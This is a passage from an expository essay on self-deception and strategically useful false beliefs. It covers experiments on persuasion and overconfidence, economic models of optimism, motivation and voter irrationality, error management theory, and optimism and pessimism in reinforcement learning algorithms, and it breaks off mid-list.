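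One answer is that the mind is divided. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Deception* (2006) gives the example of an official who destroys the records of her crimes and writes false diary entries, knowing that she will probably forget doing so. When investigators question her a year later, she reads the diary and concludes that she is innocent. She never believes that she is both guilty and innocent, because the deceiver and the victim are the same person at different times. Other philosophers divide the mind at a single moment. Some think the deceiving part is almost a separate agent with its own desires and intentions, while Donald Davidson proposed only a boundary between conflicting attitudes.

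Few everyday cases resemble the official's. A philosopher may convince herself that her article is excellent while reading the accurate criticisms in a rejection letter. A hidden part of the mind that knows the truth, forms a plan and keeps the plan secret could explain this, but it would be at least as puzzling as the self-deception itself.

Mele argues that ordinary bias is enough for self-deception. If the seller hopes that the gearbox is sound, he may remember the smooth journeys more vividly, look for more signs that it is sound, and blame the grinding noise on the cold. He ends up with a false belief that his evidence doesn't support. This can happen without his intending it, and without his ever having believed that the gearbox was faulty.

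Mele supports this with an experiment by the psychologist Ziva Kunda, in which 75 women and 86 men read an article claiming that caffeine put women at risk of a breast disease. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine were less convinced than women who consumed little. Among the men, whom the article didn't threaten, heavy consumers were slightly more convinced than light ones. When Kunda described the risk as modest, the difference among the women disappeared. The women who consumed a lot of caffeine may have read the article more critically or less carefully than the others, but nothing suggests that they set out to deceive themselves.

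Von Hippel and Trivers suggest that people can hold the truth in unconscious memories or attitudes while consciously believing something else, but most of their theory doesn't depend on this. Kurzban (2012), reviewing a later book by Trivers, quotes Trivers's definition of self-deception, in which the mind keeps true information out of consciousness and holds it unconsciously "if held at all". If the seller believes the gearbox is sound when he speaks, he avoids the signs of lying, the effort it takes and the harsher punishment for it, and the biases Mele describes can produce that belief. Unconsciously knowing the truth would be useful mainly if the sale fell through and the knowledge stopped him from driving the car over a mountain pass himself.

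Some critics object to the term "self-deception". Bandura (2011), in *Self-deception*, says that people who process information selectively are biasing themselves, and that only those who keep themselves uninformed are deceiving themselves. Vrij (2011), in *Self-deception, lying, and the ability to deceive*, notes that people who believe their own stories aren't lying. These points about wording may be fair, but a seller who believes his own false claims about a car can still persuade someone to buy a faulty one.

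### Whether people convince themselves first

Schwardmann and van der Weele (2019) tested whether people become more confident when they expect to have to persuade someone. In Munich, 288 people took a ten-minute intelligence test and were ranked in groups of four. The experimenters told half of them, the "contestants", that they could later earn €15 by convincing other participants, who played employers, that they had scored in the top two of their group. The control group did not know this yet. Everyone then privately estimated the probability that they were in the top two, under a payment scheme that rewarded honesty. Since half the participants were in the top two, the average estimate would have been 50% if people were neither overconfident nor underconfident.

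| | Control group | Expected to persuade | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Main experiment (288 people) | 57.8% | 62.0% | 4.2 points |
| Follow-up (400 people) | 54.4% | 60.8% | 6.4 points |

The main result only just reaches statistical significance, and is no longer significant without one member of the control group who gave a credence of 5%. The follow-up result is much stronger, and pooling the data gives an effect of between about 3 and 9 points.

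The follow-up also tested other explanations. McKay, Mijovic-Prelec and Prelec (2011), in *Protesting too much*, had objected that von Hippel and Trivers ignore the moral burden of lying, and people might convince themselves of something to feel less guilty about saying it. Schwardmann and van der Weele found no evidence for this motive. They also found no evidence that people were enjoying the prospect of a good result or trying to look consistent to the experimenter.

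A credence with money at stake is better evidence of belief than a boast, but very little money was at stake here. Someone who had a 50% chance of being in the top two but claimed 62% would lose about two cents on average. The experiment therefore shows that people will inflate a belief when the error costs them almost nothing. They might not if their savings were at stake.

In *Strategically delusional*, Soldà, Ke and colleagues (2020) paid some participants to form accurate beliefs about their performance on a test and others to convince a group that they had done well. Those who expected to persuade others were more likely to overestimate their performance. When they could gather information about it, they also did so in ways that brought them more positive feedback.

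In *Self-deception facilitates interpersonal persuasion*, Smith, Trivers and von Hippel (2017) looked at biased searching in more detail. They asked 306 people online to write a speech about a fictional man called Mark, with a bonus for being persuasive. Some had to make him seem likeable, some had to make him seem unlikeable, and the rest could give their honest impression. Before writing, the participants watched short videos of Mark and could stop at any break. For some, the videos began with Mark returning a wallet and ended with him punching a friend. Others saw the good deeds last.

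Participants offered a bonus for making Mark likeable stopped watching sooner if his good deeds came first. They also came to like him more, and other participants found their speeches more convincing. The opposite happened among those who had to make him unlikeable.

This fits Trivers's theory, but the writers may have stopped early simply because they already had enough material. Their good opinion of Mark may also have been reasonable, given the videos they had seen. If so, they were closer to strategic ignorance than to believing something against their evidence. Since the speeches were written, sincerity could not have improved them through voice or facial expression. If it did improve them, perhaps it made the writing warmer.

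Debating competitions provide a test outside the laboratory, because organisers can assign sides at random. In 2022 Schwardmann, Tripodi and van der Weele reported that debaters who had to argue for a motion came to think better of it, and became more confident in factual claims that supported it. Brunetti, Cameron and colleagues reanalysed the same data, allowing for the debaters' earlier beliefs and for differences between teams, and all the findings held up.

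Because the sides were assigned at random, the debaters can't have chosen the ones they already agreed with. But a debater who spends her preparation time collecting arguments for one side could be persuaded by them even if she had no wish to convince herself. *Self-Persuasion When Incentivized to Persuade Other People* (Zhang and Rand, 2024) examines whether such changes of mind are really self-deception.

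### Whether confidence persuades

Confident people may persuade others because they are charming or able, so an experimenter has to change their confidence without changing anything else. Schwardmann and van der Weele did this with partly random feedback. Before the interviews, a computer drew a black or red ball for each contestant. The ball had a 75% chance of being black if the contestant was in the top two, and a 25% chance otherwise. A black ball was therefore good news, but luck made some contestants too confident and others not confident enough.

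Each contestant then sat opposite four employers in turn and said one sentence, giving their percentage chance of being in the top two. The employers, who earned money for accurate judgements, had a few seconds to study the contestant's face and body language. Among equally successful contestants, a black ball raised the employers' ratings by about 6 points out of 100. Each extra point of private confidence added about a third of a point to the ratings.

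Employers gave higher ratings to contestants who claimed higher percentages. But when two contestants claimed the same percentage, the one with the higher private credence was rated higher. If both claimed 80%, but one had a credence of 70% and the other 50%, the estimates imply that the first would be rated about 6 points higher. This is the experiment's closest test of Trivers's original idea that others can detect sincerity. The evidence is weaker than the comparison between black and red balls, though, because contestants chose what to claim. A contestant could also have got much of the benefit by exaggerating without believing the exaggeration, since claiming an extra point raised the rating about as much as believing an extra point.

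The prospect of the interviews had made contestants only 4 to 6 points more confident, which would raise their ratings by 1 or 2 points. But only the two contestants with the highest ratings could win, so a slightly better rating could move someone from third place to second. In an earlier draft, Schwardmann and van der Weele (2016) estimated that this self-deception increased a contestant's expected earnings from the interviews by 20%.

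These gains lowered other contestants' ratings, because each employer's four ratings had to add up to 200. If all four contestants had become equally more persuasive, none would have gained. Such self-deception can therefore benefit a person who practises it without benefiting the group.

Scientific American describes a study in which von Hippel and other researchers looked for longer-term benefits by following almost 1,000 Australian schoolboys for two years. Boys who overrated their athletic ability became more popular. Overrating their intelligence did not predict a rise in popularity, possibly because sport mattered more to these boys. Neither kind of overconfidence predicted better mental health or better performance, which counts against the rival explanations that overconfidence exists to comfort or motivate people. But the study was observational, so something else, such as an early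 growth spurt, might have made some boys both overconfident and popular.

### How well people detect lies

Vrij's main objection is that von Hippel and Trivers assume people are quite good at detecting lies, when the research suggests they aren't. If listeners seldom notice a lie, a liar has little to gain by believing it. The US National Communication Association reports that people average about 54% accuracy when judging whether someone is lying, while guessing would give 50%. Nearly all studies find accuracy within 10 points of this figure, and police officers do no better than students.

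This puts a rough limit on how much self-deception can help by hiding the signs of lying. If half of all statements are true, an accuracy of 54% means that listeners believe true statements 8 points more often than lies, such as 60% of true statements and 52% of lies. At best, believing in the faulty gearbox would make the seller as convincing as an honest man, raising his chance of a sale by 8 points. If the sale is worth £1,000 to him, he gains £80 on average. But suppose his belief also leads him to take the car on holiday, with a 10% chance of a £1,000 breakdown. He then loses £100 on average, so he would do better to lie. If buyers were 64% accurate, the gap would be 28 points, worth £280, and he would do better to deceive himself.

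Defenders of the theory reply that laboratory studies underestimate how well people detect lies. Schwardmann and van der Weele note that outside the laboratory people try to deceive spouses, recruiters and loan officers, who know them better or have more at stake than a stranger in an experiment. Ten Brinke, Vohs and Carney (2016) give this reply some support in a review. They point out that a false accusation can damage the accuser's reputation, so people may notice more than they are willing to say. Indirect measures suggest that people may detect lies without being aware of it, and people seem to judge better when they have more to lose from being deceived.

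The reply is only partly convincing. Schwardmann and van der Weele's draft cites an experiment in which buyers who met sellers face to face caught the dishonest ones more often than chance, but a richer setting made little difference. Spouses and colleagues may also catch lies through outside information or hard evidence, which ten Brinke and colleagues observe is often needed to catch a liar. A wife who finds a hotel receipt would doubt her husband's story however sincerely he told it. The risk of being caught this way gives people no reason to hide the signs of lying, though it may give them a reason to look honestly mistaken.

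Trivers's theory predicts that self-deception is more useful against better lie detectors. Schwardmann and van der Weele tried to test this directly by giving some employers a three-minute lesson in spotting liars. They expected a contestant's true confidence to matter more to these employers, but in their draft they reported that it stopped mattering. By 2019 they had concluded that the data were hard to interpret, because by accident very few contestants in this part of the experiment had received misleading feedback. It therefore remains unclear whether the prediction is correct.

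Most people who lie in laboratory experiments know they are lying, and they usually go undetected. So people probably don't need to believe a falsehood to tell it convincingly to a stranger. This objection is weaker against the theory's other claims, because self-deceivers might still save effort, escape punishment or impress people with their confidence.

### Whether self-deception evolved for persuasion

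Overconfidence could help people persuade others without having evolved for that purpose. It might be a by-product of how the mind works in general. Mele notes that people testing an idea tend to look for evidence that confirms it, even if they don't care whether it is true. If they hope it is true, the same habit will tend to produce flattering beliefs, whether or not they have anyone to persuade. Listeners may trust confident speakers because confidence is often a sign of knowledge, and this would make overconfident speakers more persuasive too.

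The Munich experiments count against the simplest version of this view, since people became more confident when they expected to have to persuade someone. But this increase in confidence could be a learned habit. Players in the Copenhagen bargaining experiment seemed to learn over 15 rounds that being visibly ignorant helped them, and people have had years to learn that they argue better for things they believe. Experiments on adults can show that self-deception responds to incentives without showing that this response is inherited.

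*Get thee to a laboratory* (Dunning, 2011) suggests that natural selection might instead have made people better at deceiving others without deceiving themselves. For instance, someone who felt no guilt or fear when lying about a car's faulty gearbox would show few signs of lying, and he would still know about the fault when deciding whether to take the car on holiday.

The cognitive scientist Hugo Mercier doubts that overconfidence benefits people in the long run. The contestants in Munich met each employer for a few seconds and never had to prove their ability. A manager who hires an overconfident applicant will see the applicant's work and may trust her later claims less. So a car seller who meets each buyer once may profit from believing that all his cars are good, but a village mechanic with the same overconfidence would soon lose his customers.

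## Beliefs that comfort, motivate or guard against costly errors

A false belief can also help someone who has nobody to persuade. It may make her happier, get her to do something she would otherwise put off, or keep her from a mistake that would do far more harm than the opposite mistake. In each case, it is hard to show that she couldn't get the same benefit from an accurate belief and a sensible choice.

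### The pleasure of looking forward

People enjoy looking forward to good things, so how happy someone is today depends partly on what she expects. In *Optimal Expectations*, Brunnermeier and Parker (2005) build an economic theory on this, defining a person's well-being as her average happiness over time, from both what she expects and what she gets. They call the beliefs that maximise it optimal expectations. Optimism makes her happier while she waits but worse off later, because she makes choices that suit a better world than the real one.

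Suppose a potter is preparing for a craft fair that has a 50% chance of being busy. Making x crates of pots takes 10x² in effort, and they bring in 20x if the fair is busy and nothing otherwise. If her credence in a busy fair is p, her best choice is to make p crates, and she expects a net payoff of 10p². Each unit she expects also gives her 0.2 units of pleasure in the meantime. The table compares several credences with the accurate one.

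| Credence in a busy fair | Extra pleasure beforehand | Average loss at the fair | Net effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.22 | 0.10 | +0.12 |
| 0.7 | 0.48 | 0.40 | +0.08 |
| 0.8 | 0.78 | 0.90 | −0.12 |

Doubling the error from 0.1 to 0.2 roughly doubles the pleasure but quadruples the loss. Economists call the gain first-order and the loss second-order. The loss starts small because the potter's earnings barely change when she makes slightly more or fewer pots than the best number. A little optimism therefore makes her better off, and her best credence is 0.625.

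In this theory, optimism benefits the potter only through the pleasure it gives, and any change it makes to her choices leaves her worse off. The theory therefore predicts the largest errors where they do little harm or are especially enjoyable, as with a lottery ticket, which costs little and allows a week of daydreaming. Brunnermeier and Parker assume, however, that a person can believe her number will win only if she has a ticket.

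Their theory also implies that identical people may come to disagree. In one example, they trade a risky share that has a 75% chance of doing well. In equilibrium, 78% of them believe the chance is 82% and buy the share, while the other 22% believe it is 38% and bet against it. Nobody believes the true figure of 75%, because betting either way gives people something to look forward to.

The potter would need the accurate credence to work out how optimistic to be, so Brunnermeier and Parker suppose that the process is unconscious. They suggest that people start out too hopeful and think harder when they have more to lose, but admit that this account of the brain is speculative.

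It is also unclear why such a process would have evolved. Trimmer and colleagues point out that natural selection acts on behaviour, whatever the animal feels. A cheerful animal and a miserable one that behave alike can expect the same number of offspring, and the potter's optimism only makes her decisions worse. Brunnermeier and Parker reply that happiness is linked to better health, which would make comfort useful. They also argue that many economic environments favour people who take more risks, but in that case optimism helps by changing what people do rather than by comforting them.

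### False beliefs that cost a voter almost nothing

Caplan's *The Myth of the Rational Voter* applies a similar trade-off to politics. He treats irrationality as a good whose price is the wealth a person gives up by holding a false belief, and he argues that people buy more of it when it is cheaper. The price is very low for a voter because her vote is unlikely to change the outcome, which is also why she gains little from studying politicians' records. If a false belief about foreign trade leads her to vote for a policy that would cost her $10,000, and her vote has a one in ten million chance of deciding the election, her expected loss is a tenth of a cent, so she has little financial reason to give up the belief if she likes it.

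Holding the belief costs a single voter little, but if ten million voters make the same mistake and the policy passes, each of them loses $10,000. Caplan compares this to pollution from cars, where each driver barely affects the air he breathes but a million drivers make it much worse.

Caplan argues that people become more rational when their errors have worse consequences for them. Marxist philosophers in the Soviet Union objected to modern genetics and modern physics. Stalin supported Trofim Lysenko, a quack who rejected genetics, and thousands of biologists lost their jobs. But when the head of the atomic project asked whether relativity and quantum mechanics were also unacceptable, its chief scientist told him that without them there would be no bomb. The planned purge of physics never happened. Caplan also notes that people who make confident predictions often become cautious when someone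 offers them a bet.

These examples fit the theory, though Caplan accepts that examples can't prove it. Stalin may have had the same doubts about both sciences but cared more about bombs than crops. Someone who refuses a bet may dislike gambling, or may never have believed what he said.

Bennett and Friedman (2008), in *The Irrelevance of Economic Theory to Understanding Economic Ignorance*, object that most voters don't know much economics. They accuse Caplan of assuming, without evidence, that voters knowingly choose bad policies. Caplan's account only requires voters to watch for questions where a mistake would seriously harm them, think carefully about those, and believe what feels best about the rest. They don't have to see the truth and then reject it. But this makes his voter look much like one who is merely ignorant, since neither has examined the question.

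The pattern of voters' errors can help show whether they are guessing or holding beliefs for pleasure. If they were only guessing, their mistakes would tend to cancel out. Caplan cites a 1996 survey in which 1,510 Americans and 250 economists differed significantly on 34 of 37 questions, with the public much more suspicious of trade and markets. That counts against guessing, but it doesn't show that people hold these beliefs for pleasure, because untrained intuition could mislead most people in the same direction. The public was also more pessimistic about the economy than the economists were, which is hard to explain as a belief held for comfort.

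### Getting oneself to make an effort

A false belief can motivate, as well as comfort, someone who has trouble acting on her own plans. Present bias means giving more weight to what happens now than to what happens later. Suppose a musician can practise tomorrow for an audition that she can't pass without practising. Measured in the same units, the effort of practising is 4.5 and the benefit of passing, which comes some weeks later, is 10. Tonight, the effort and the benefit are both in the future, so she gives them the same weight. When the time comes to start, she counts anything still in the future at half its value.

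| True chance of passing if she practises | Value of practising, as she sees it tonight | Value when it is time to start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.8 | 8 − 4.5 = 3.5 | 4 − 4.5 = −0.5 |
| 0.3 | 3 − 4.5 = −1.5 | 1.5 − 4.5 = −3 |

Tonight she wants to practise tomorrow if her chance is above 0.45, but when tomorrow comes she will practise only if she thinks it is above 0.9. If her true chance is 0.8, she will stay in bed if her belief is accurate, but with a credence of 0.95 she would practise and gain 3.5 on average. If her true chance is 0.3, she would lose 1.5 on average with the same credence. So overconfidence helps her only if her true chance is between 0.45 and 0.9.

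In *Self-Confidence and Personal Motivation*, Bénabou and Tirole (2002) use this conflict to explain why people protect their self-confidence. Suppose there is a 60% chance that the musician is good enough to be certain of passing, and a 40% chance that she is a weaker player with an 80% chance of passing. Her overall chance is 92%, so she will practise and expects to gain 4.7. If she accepted a teacher's free offer to tell her which kind of player she is, she would practise only after hearing the better news. That would lower her expected gain to 3.3 (0.6 × 5.5), so she should refuse the offer.

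A less confident musician should accept the feedback. If her overall chance were below 0.9, she wouldn't practise without feedback, so hearing the truth could only help. Confident people may therefore have more reason to avoid feedback than people who already doubt themselves. Bénabou and Tirole use the same idea to explain why people sometimes sabotage their own performance. In some experiments, people with fragile self-confidence chose to take a performance-impairing drug before an intelligence test. Similarly, the musician might stay out late before a practice audition so that she would learn little about her ability from a bad result.

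Ignorance can also help someone resist temptation. *Strategic Ignorance as a Self-Disciplining Device* (Carrillo and Mariotti, 2000) models a person who enjoys something now that may harm him later, and who can find out for free how harmful it is. Suppose a man can have a dessert every evening. It gives him 4 units of pleasure and does either 6 or 14 units of harm later, with equal probability. He gives later harm half its weight, so the expected harm counts as 5 and he refuses the dessert. If he learned that the harm was only 6, he would count it as 3 and eat the dessert every evening, even though he would want himself to refuse it on future evenings.

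He may prefer ignorance even with the dessert in front of him. If the news were good, he would eat tonight's dessert, which is worth 1 to him now (4 − 3), but he would also eat one every evening afterwards. From tonight's point of view, each of those later desserts is worth −1 (half of 4 − 6). If he expects more than one later evening, he does better not to find out. Carrillo and Mariotti prove that in their model, strategic ignorance is better than complete learning at every stage of the person's life.

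People may avoid the same information for the opposite reason, to give themselves an excuse to indulge. In *Strategic self-ignorance*, an experiment with restaurant-style meals, 58% of participants chose to ignore free calorie information, and those at risk ate significantly more calories as a result. Refusing to look is therefore not by itself evidence of self-discipline.

Present bias often has better remedies than a false belief. The musician could promise a friend to pay an immediate penalty worth 1 to her if she doesn't start practising. With a 0.8 chance of passing, she would rather practise than pay. If she discovered overnight that her chance was only 0.3, she would pay and lose 1, which is less than the 1.5 she would lose through overconfidence. She would also still have an accurate credence when deciding whether to give up her job. Overconfidence is most useful to people who can't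 arrange a penalty like this.

Confidence may also reduce effort. A student who only needs to pass an exam may stop studying once she thinks she is good enough. Bénabou and Tirole suggest that this is why some people play down their past successes, a habit psychologists call defensive pessimism.

### Forgetting bad news

The musician can't simply decide to have a credence of 0.95. Bénabou and Tirole suppose that people can influence what they remember, for example by rereading praise and throwing away criticism. But someone who does this may realise that her memory is selective, so if she can't recall any criticism, she has to consider that she may have forgotten some.

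Suppose that before each audition she is equally likely to hear bad news about her playing or to hear nothing. Her chance of passing is 0.8 after bad news and 0.95 otherwise. If she remembers everything, she practises only when there is no bad news, and gains 5 half the time, or 2.5 on average. If she always forgets bad news and knows this about herself, she loses the confidence she would have had when there was none. She always puts her chance of passing at 0.875, so she never practises.

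Always forgetting bad news would work if the news lowered her chance only to 0.87. Her credence would then be 0.91, so she would always practise and gain 4.6 on average. Whether the habit helps depends on how far the bad news lowers her chance.

A harmful habit of forgetting may be hard to break. If the musician normally remembered everything, she would take recalling no criticism as a sign that she had received none, so she would be tempted to forget bad news just once. The more often she forgets, the less she trusts her memory, which reduces the risk that forgetting will make her overconfident. Bénabou and Tirole show that similar people may therefore settle into different habits, some honest with themselves and others in denial.

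In their model, most people can also overrate themselves even if everyone reasons correctly from what they remember, so surveys of self-confidence are easy to misread. In one survey they mention, 94% of college professors thought they were better than their average colleague. Suppose that 80 people in a group of 100 have a 0.4 chance of success and the other 20 have a 0.9 chance, but all of them have forgotten which chance is theirs. Each person reasonably puts their own chance at 0.5. Eighty people then overrate themselves by 0.1 and twenty underrate themselves by 0.4, so the errors average zero.

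### When one mistake costs more than the other

A hiker sees something on the path that may be a snake or a stick. A bite would be 100 times as bad as jumping back, so he should jump whenever the chance of a snake is above 1%. He will therefore usually jump away from sticks. The political scientist Dominic Johnson (2013) suggests that similar reasoning might improve practical decisions, such as how strong an earthquake nuclear facilities should be able to withstand.

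Error management theory explains human biases by the fact that some mistakes do more harm than others. The psychologists Martie Haselton and Daniel Nettle argue that natural selection may have favoured biased reasoning because it leads people to make the less harmful mistake. A well-known example is the claim that men tend to overestimate women's sexual interest in them, supposedly because, in the evolutionary past, a missed chance to have children was worse for a man than a rejection.

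McKay and Efferson (2010), in *The Subtleties of Error Management*, reply that the theory often fails to separate biased beliefs from biased behaviour. The hiker can accurately put the chance that he has seen a snake at 5% and still jump, because staying put would cost him 5 on average. Similarly, a man can approach a woman while correctly thinking she will probably turn him down. If this is all the theory amounts to, it adds nothing to the standard advice to maximise expected utility.

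To show that the false belief itself is useful, the theory needs a further assumption, which McKay and Efferson identify as a limit on people's ability to form accurate, Bayesian beliefs. A related limit on how an animal can use its beliefs shows why such constraints matter. Suppose an animal can act only on whichever possibility it thinks more likely. With an accurate credence of 5%, it would ignore the snake. If its brain exaggerated the danger enough to push the credence above 50%, it would jump and save 4 on average. Because the animal can't add caution when it decides how to act, its beliefs have to be cautious instead. Designers of some machine-learning systems use deliberately cautious estimates for the same reason.

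The exaggerated belief would also affect other decisions. An animal that only jumps loses a moment, but one convinced that snakes are everywhere may abandon a good feeding ground. People seem able to be cautious without being mistaken. Trimmer and colleagues note that many people avoid snakes that are clearly behind glass. These people probably don't believe that the snakes can reach them.

Biased beliefs are therefore difficult to infer from cautious behaviour. *The evolution of distorted beliefs vs. mistaken choices under asymmetric error costs* (Efferson, McKay and Fehr, 2020) sets out three possible explanations for unjustified beliefs and harmful choices. People may be responding to current costs, acting on an inherited bias that suited their ancestors, or copying others. A man who won't eat wild mushrooms could be doing any of these. *Error Management Theory and the Ability to Bias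 Belief and Doubt* (2024) proposes a more flexible version of the theory, in which people evolved an ability to bias themselves according to experience and culture. This would let the bias change when the costs do, but it also makes the theory harder to test, since it can fit almost any pattern of belief.

### Overconfidence in contests

In 2011 Johnson and another political scientist, James Fowler, published a model in which overconfidence can evolve because of what people gain from contests. Two individuals each decide whether to claim a resource. If only one claims it, he gets it without a fight. If both do, they fight, which harms both, and the stronger one wins the resource. Each claims the resource if he thinks he is stronger, but neither can judge the other's strength perfectly.

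An overconfident individual will sometimes claim a resource from a stronger rival who misjudges him and stays away. Suppose the resource is worth 10, each side loses 3 if they fight, and a stronger rival fails to claim 30% of the time. Someone who always claims against such rivals gains 0.9 on average (0.3 × 10 − 0.7 × 3), while someone who correctly thinks he is weaker gets nothing. If each side lost 5 in a fight, the overconfident individual would lose 0.5 on average. If stronger rivals always recognised their advantage, he would have to fight and would lose every time. In the model, overconfidence is therefore beneficial only when the resource is valuable enough compared with the losses from fighting and people are unsure who is stronger.

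McKay and Efferson's point applies here too. Overconfident individuals do well in the model because everyone in it has to follow the rule "claim if you think you are stronger". Someone who knew he was weaker but could work out the odds would claim the resource just as often, and he would know when to stop if fights became more harmful. Overconfidence makes up for a poor rule, so the model best explains overconfidence in animals or people who can't easily follow a better one.

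### Positive illusions and depressive realism

McKay and Dennett (2009), in *The Evolution of Misbelief*, looked for false beliefs that natural selection has favoured for their own sake. They excluded beliefs that result from a breakdown, such as delusions caused by brain damage, and mistakes that happen to help once. They also excluded cases like the hiker's, where a cautious policy would explain the behaviour without any false belief. Of the candidates they considered, they thought only positive illusions qualified. These are mildly flattering beliefs about oneself, one's control over events and one's future.

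Shelley Taylor and Jonathon Brown argued in 1988 that such illusions are normal in mentally healthy people and help keep them healthy. Part of the support came from an experiment that Lauren Alloy and Lyn Abramson published in 1979. Students chose whether to press a button and then estimated how much control they had over a green light. Students who weren't depressed overestimated their control in some versions of the task, while depressed students were more accurate. Psychologists called this depressive realism, and it became known as the "sadder but wiser" finding.

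Later evidence has been much weaker. Michael Moore and David Fresco pooled 75 studies in 2012 and found only a very small difference between depressed and non-depressed people, with both groups somewhat too positive on average. In 2022 Amelia Dev, Don Moore and colleagues ran a version of the button experiment with about 250 people online and 134 students, and didn't find the original effect in either sample. Online, people with more symptoms of depression overestimated their control more. Depression therefore doesn't seem to make people reliably more accurate, and the experiment no longer gives much reason to think that mental health depends on illusion.

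Flattering beliefs might still make people happier. In 2019, Michael Dufner and colleagues reviewed 299 samples with about 127,000 people and found that those who overrated themselves tended to be more satisfied with life and less depressed. In some studies that followed people over time, overrating oneself predicted later improvements. Strangers also tended to think well of people who overrated themselves, but this advantage disappeared among people who had known them longer.

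The effect of an illusion about oneself is hard to separate from the effect of a high opinion of oneself, which may be justified. Sarah Humberg and colleagues (2019) tried to separate the two using data from about 2,800 people whose reasoning or vocabulary had been tested. For most measures of well-being and social success, how highly people rated their ability mattered, but how far that rating exceeded their test score usually added little. The researchers also found little support for the popular idea that a small illusion is best.

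A talented person who knows she is talented probably gets much the same benefit as someone who wrongly thinks she is. That fits the idea that flattering beliefs are comforting, but happiness may also lead people to rate themselves more generously. McKay and Dennett's claim is about natural selection, so it needs evidence that people who overrated themselves left more descendants than equally able people who didn't. Neither happiness nor popularity with strangers is a good measure of that.

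## Optimism and pessimism in reinforcement learning

Designers of learning programs sometimes bias them on purpose, much as natural selection may have biased people towards the less harmful mistake. In some settings the program treats an uncertain option as better than the program's best estimate of it, and in others as worse, and the designers can prove that the program does well as a result. It is harder to say whether the program has a false belief or only acts as if it did.

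Reinforcement learning is a kind of machine learning in which a program, the agent, takes actions, receives numerical rewards and learns to collect more total reward. The agent has to divide its time between exploiting the option that has done best so far and exploring options it knows less about. A policy is a rule for choosing an action in each situation. The agent's regret is the total reward it loses by not following the best policy from the start.

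In offline learning, the agent chooses a policy using only a fixed dataset of past actions and their results, and can't explore. Jiang and Xie (2025) explain in *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* that this suits areas such as medicine and teaching, where a program that experimented on real patients or students could harm them.

### Three choices from the same data

Suppose a delivery firm's program can send a van by one of three routes, and each trip earns a score from 0 (hours late) to 1 (on time). After 105 trips, the program gives each route an index:

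average score ± √(2 ln t / n)

Here t is the total number of trips, n is the number taken by that route, and ln is the natural logarithm. The second part measures uncertainty and shrinks as the van uses the route more. An optimistic program adds it, and a pessimistic one subtracts it.

| Route | Trips | Average score | Uncertainty | Optimistic index | Pessimistic index |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
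| A | 100 | 0.60 | 0.305 | 0.905 | 0.295 |
| B | 4 | 0.75 | 1.525 | 2.275 | −0.775 |
| C | 1 | 0.50 | 3.051 | 3.551 | −2.551 |

The optimistic program picks C, a program that goes by the plain averages picks B, and the pessimistic program picks A, even though all three have the same data, averages and measure of uncertainty.

Which of them chooses best depends on what happens next. If the van will make thousands more trips, one slow trip by C loses little time and helps show whether C is worth using again. If the firm has to sign a contract now for a single route, A is the safer choice, because B's higher average comes from only four trips.

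### Optimism when the agent can keep learning

Suppose the optimistic program sends the van by C twice more and C scores 0.50 both times. C's index falls to 2.26, just below B's, which is now 2.28, so the program switches to B. If C had scored close to 1 each time, the program would have correctly stayed with it. The agent collects a high reward if its optimism is right, and otherwise soon gets evidence that lowers the index.

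This reasoning limits regret. If each route's true average lies between its pessimistic and optimistic indices, the best route's optimistic index is at least as high as its true average, and the program picks a route whose optimistic index is at least that high. (After 105 trips in total, the chance that the true average of a route taken a given number of times lies outside its indices is at most about 1 in 60 million, if the scores are independent.) The chosen route's true average is below its own optimistic index by at most twice its uncertainty, so it is also below the best route's true average by at most that amount. Each trip on the chosen route reduces that uncertainty.

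Adding up these losses over T trips and K routes gives a total regret of at most about 4√(2KT ln T), once the van has tried each route. With three routes, this bound is about 2,970 after 10,000 trips (0.30 a trip) and about 36,400 after a million (0.036 a trip). The program will probably do much better than this, but even at the bound, its average loss shrinks towards zero.

In most reinforcement learning problems, an action also affects which situation the agent faces next, so the agent may have to plan several steps ahead to reach something unfamiliar. *The many faces of optimism* (Szita and Lőrincz, 2008) describes an algorithm, R-MAX, that does this. It starts with a model in which every action leads to an imaginary state that gives the maximum reward forever. The agent follows the best plan according to this model. Once it has tried an action in some situation often enough to know its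 effects precisely, it replaces the imaginary result with the real one. At any time, its plan either does nearly as well as possible in the real world or takes it somewhere it has more to learn. Because the number of situations and actions is finite, it can't keep finding more to learn forever.

UCRL2, an algorithm published in 2010 by Thomas Jaksch, Ronald Ortner and Peter Auer, keeps a range of models that fit the data and follows the best plan for the most favourable one. It makes a new plan whenever it has doubled its experience of some action in some situation. With high probability, its regret after T steps is at most about D × S × √(A × T), leaving out a constant and a slowly growing factor. S is the number of situations, A is the number of actions, and D is the average time it takes to travel between the two situations that are furthest apart, by the quickest route. If the number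 of steps grows a hundredfold, the bound grows only about tenfold. The bound includes D because an agent must be able to recover from its mistakes. If it could fall into a pit and never get out, D would be infinite and the bound would not limit its regret.

Szita and Lőrincz tested optimism in a 50-by-50 maze with a reward of 1,000 in the corner opposite the start and 500 in each of the other two corners. They compared their optimistic program with a common method of exploring, which takes the action that looks best most of the time and a random one otherwise. When 20% of actions were random, none of the common method's 20 runs learned a policy at least 95% as good as the best possible one. When 40% were random, four did. The optimistic program succeeded in all 20 runs, after about 19,000 steps. Random moves rarely take an agent far in one direction, but an optimistic agent plans a route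 to the far corner because it treats that corner as valuable until it has been there.

### Pessimism when the data are fixed

An offline agent never gets the disappointing trip that would correct its optimism. Even plain averages can mislead it. *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (Rashidinejad, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which one option always gives a reward of 0.5, while each of the others gives 1 a quarter of the time and 0 otherwise. Suppose the dataset contains 480 trials of the good option and one trial of each of 20 poor ones. There is a 99.7% chance that at least one poor option gave 1 in its only trial. If so, a program that chooses the option with the highest average will pick a lucky one and get 0.25 on average instead of 0.5. With the index used for the van, the good option's pessimistic value is 0.34 and a lucky option's is −2.53,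 so a pessimistic program chooses the good option.

Jin, Yang and Wang (2020) call this problem spurious correlation in *Is Pessimism Provably Efficient for Offline RL?* In their main example, an option's average score is as likely to be too high as too low, but the highest of many averages is usually too high. Good luck makes an option look better than it is and the program more likely to choose it.

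To see how pessimism solves the problem, write V for the true value of a policy and L for the program's pessimistic estimate of it. Li, Ma and Srebro (2022), in *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓp Confidence Sets*, split the program's loss into three terms:

V(best) − V(chosen) = [V(best) − L(best)] + [L(best) − L(chosen)] + [L(chosen) − V(chosen)]

1. V(best) − L(best) is the amount by which the program underrates the best policy.
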